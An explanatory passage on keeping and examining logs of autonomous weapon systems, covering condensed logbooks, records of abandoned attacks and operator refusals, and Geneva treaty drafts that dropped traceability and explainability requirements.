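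Devitt suggests that the logbook of an autonomous craft could condense long uneventful periods and draw a person's attention to changes or ambiguities. An Australian uncrewed vessel, the Bluebottle, already works roughly like this on surveillance voyages. A summary like this would help an operator, but investigators would still need the full record. Software that condensed the log could have left out B's relay of A's report, because it might have looked like routine traffic.

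Logs should cover attacks the group abandoned as well as those it carried out. If C attacked one bus and turned away from 300, its software has a different problem than if it attacked one of only two buses it encountered. Records of the attacks operators refused would also show whether their approval is a real check, which the published account of the Swarm Forge trial does not show.

The Geneva text may do little to require any of this. According to the ICRC's paper, the July 2026 draft required weapons to be traceable, explainable, predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final September version dropped all four terms, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The December 2025 draft had also said that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents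 that may have broken the laws of war. Armies can keep detailed logs without a treaty, but they would then also decide whether outsiders may examine them.
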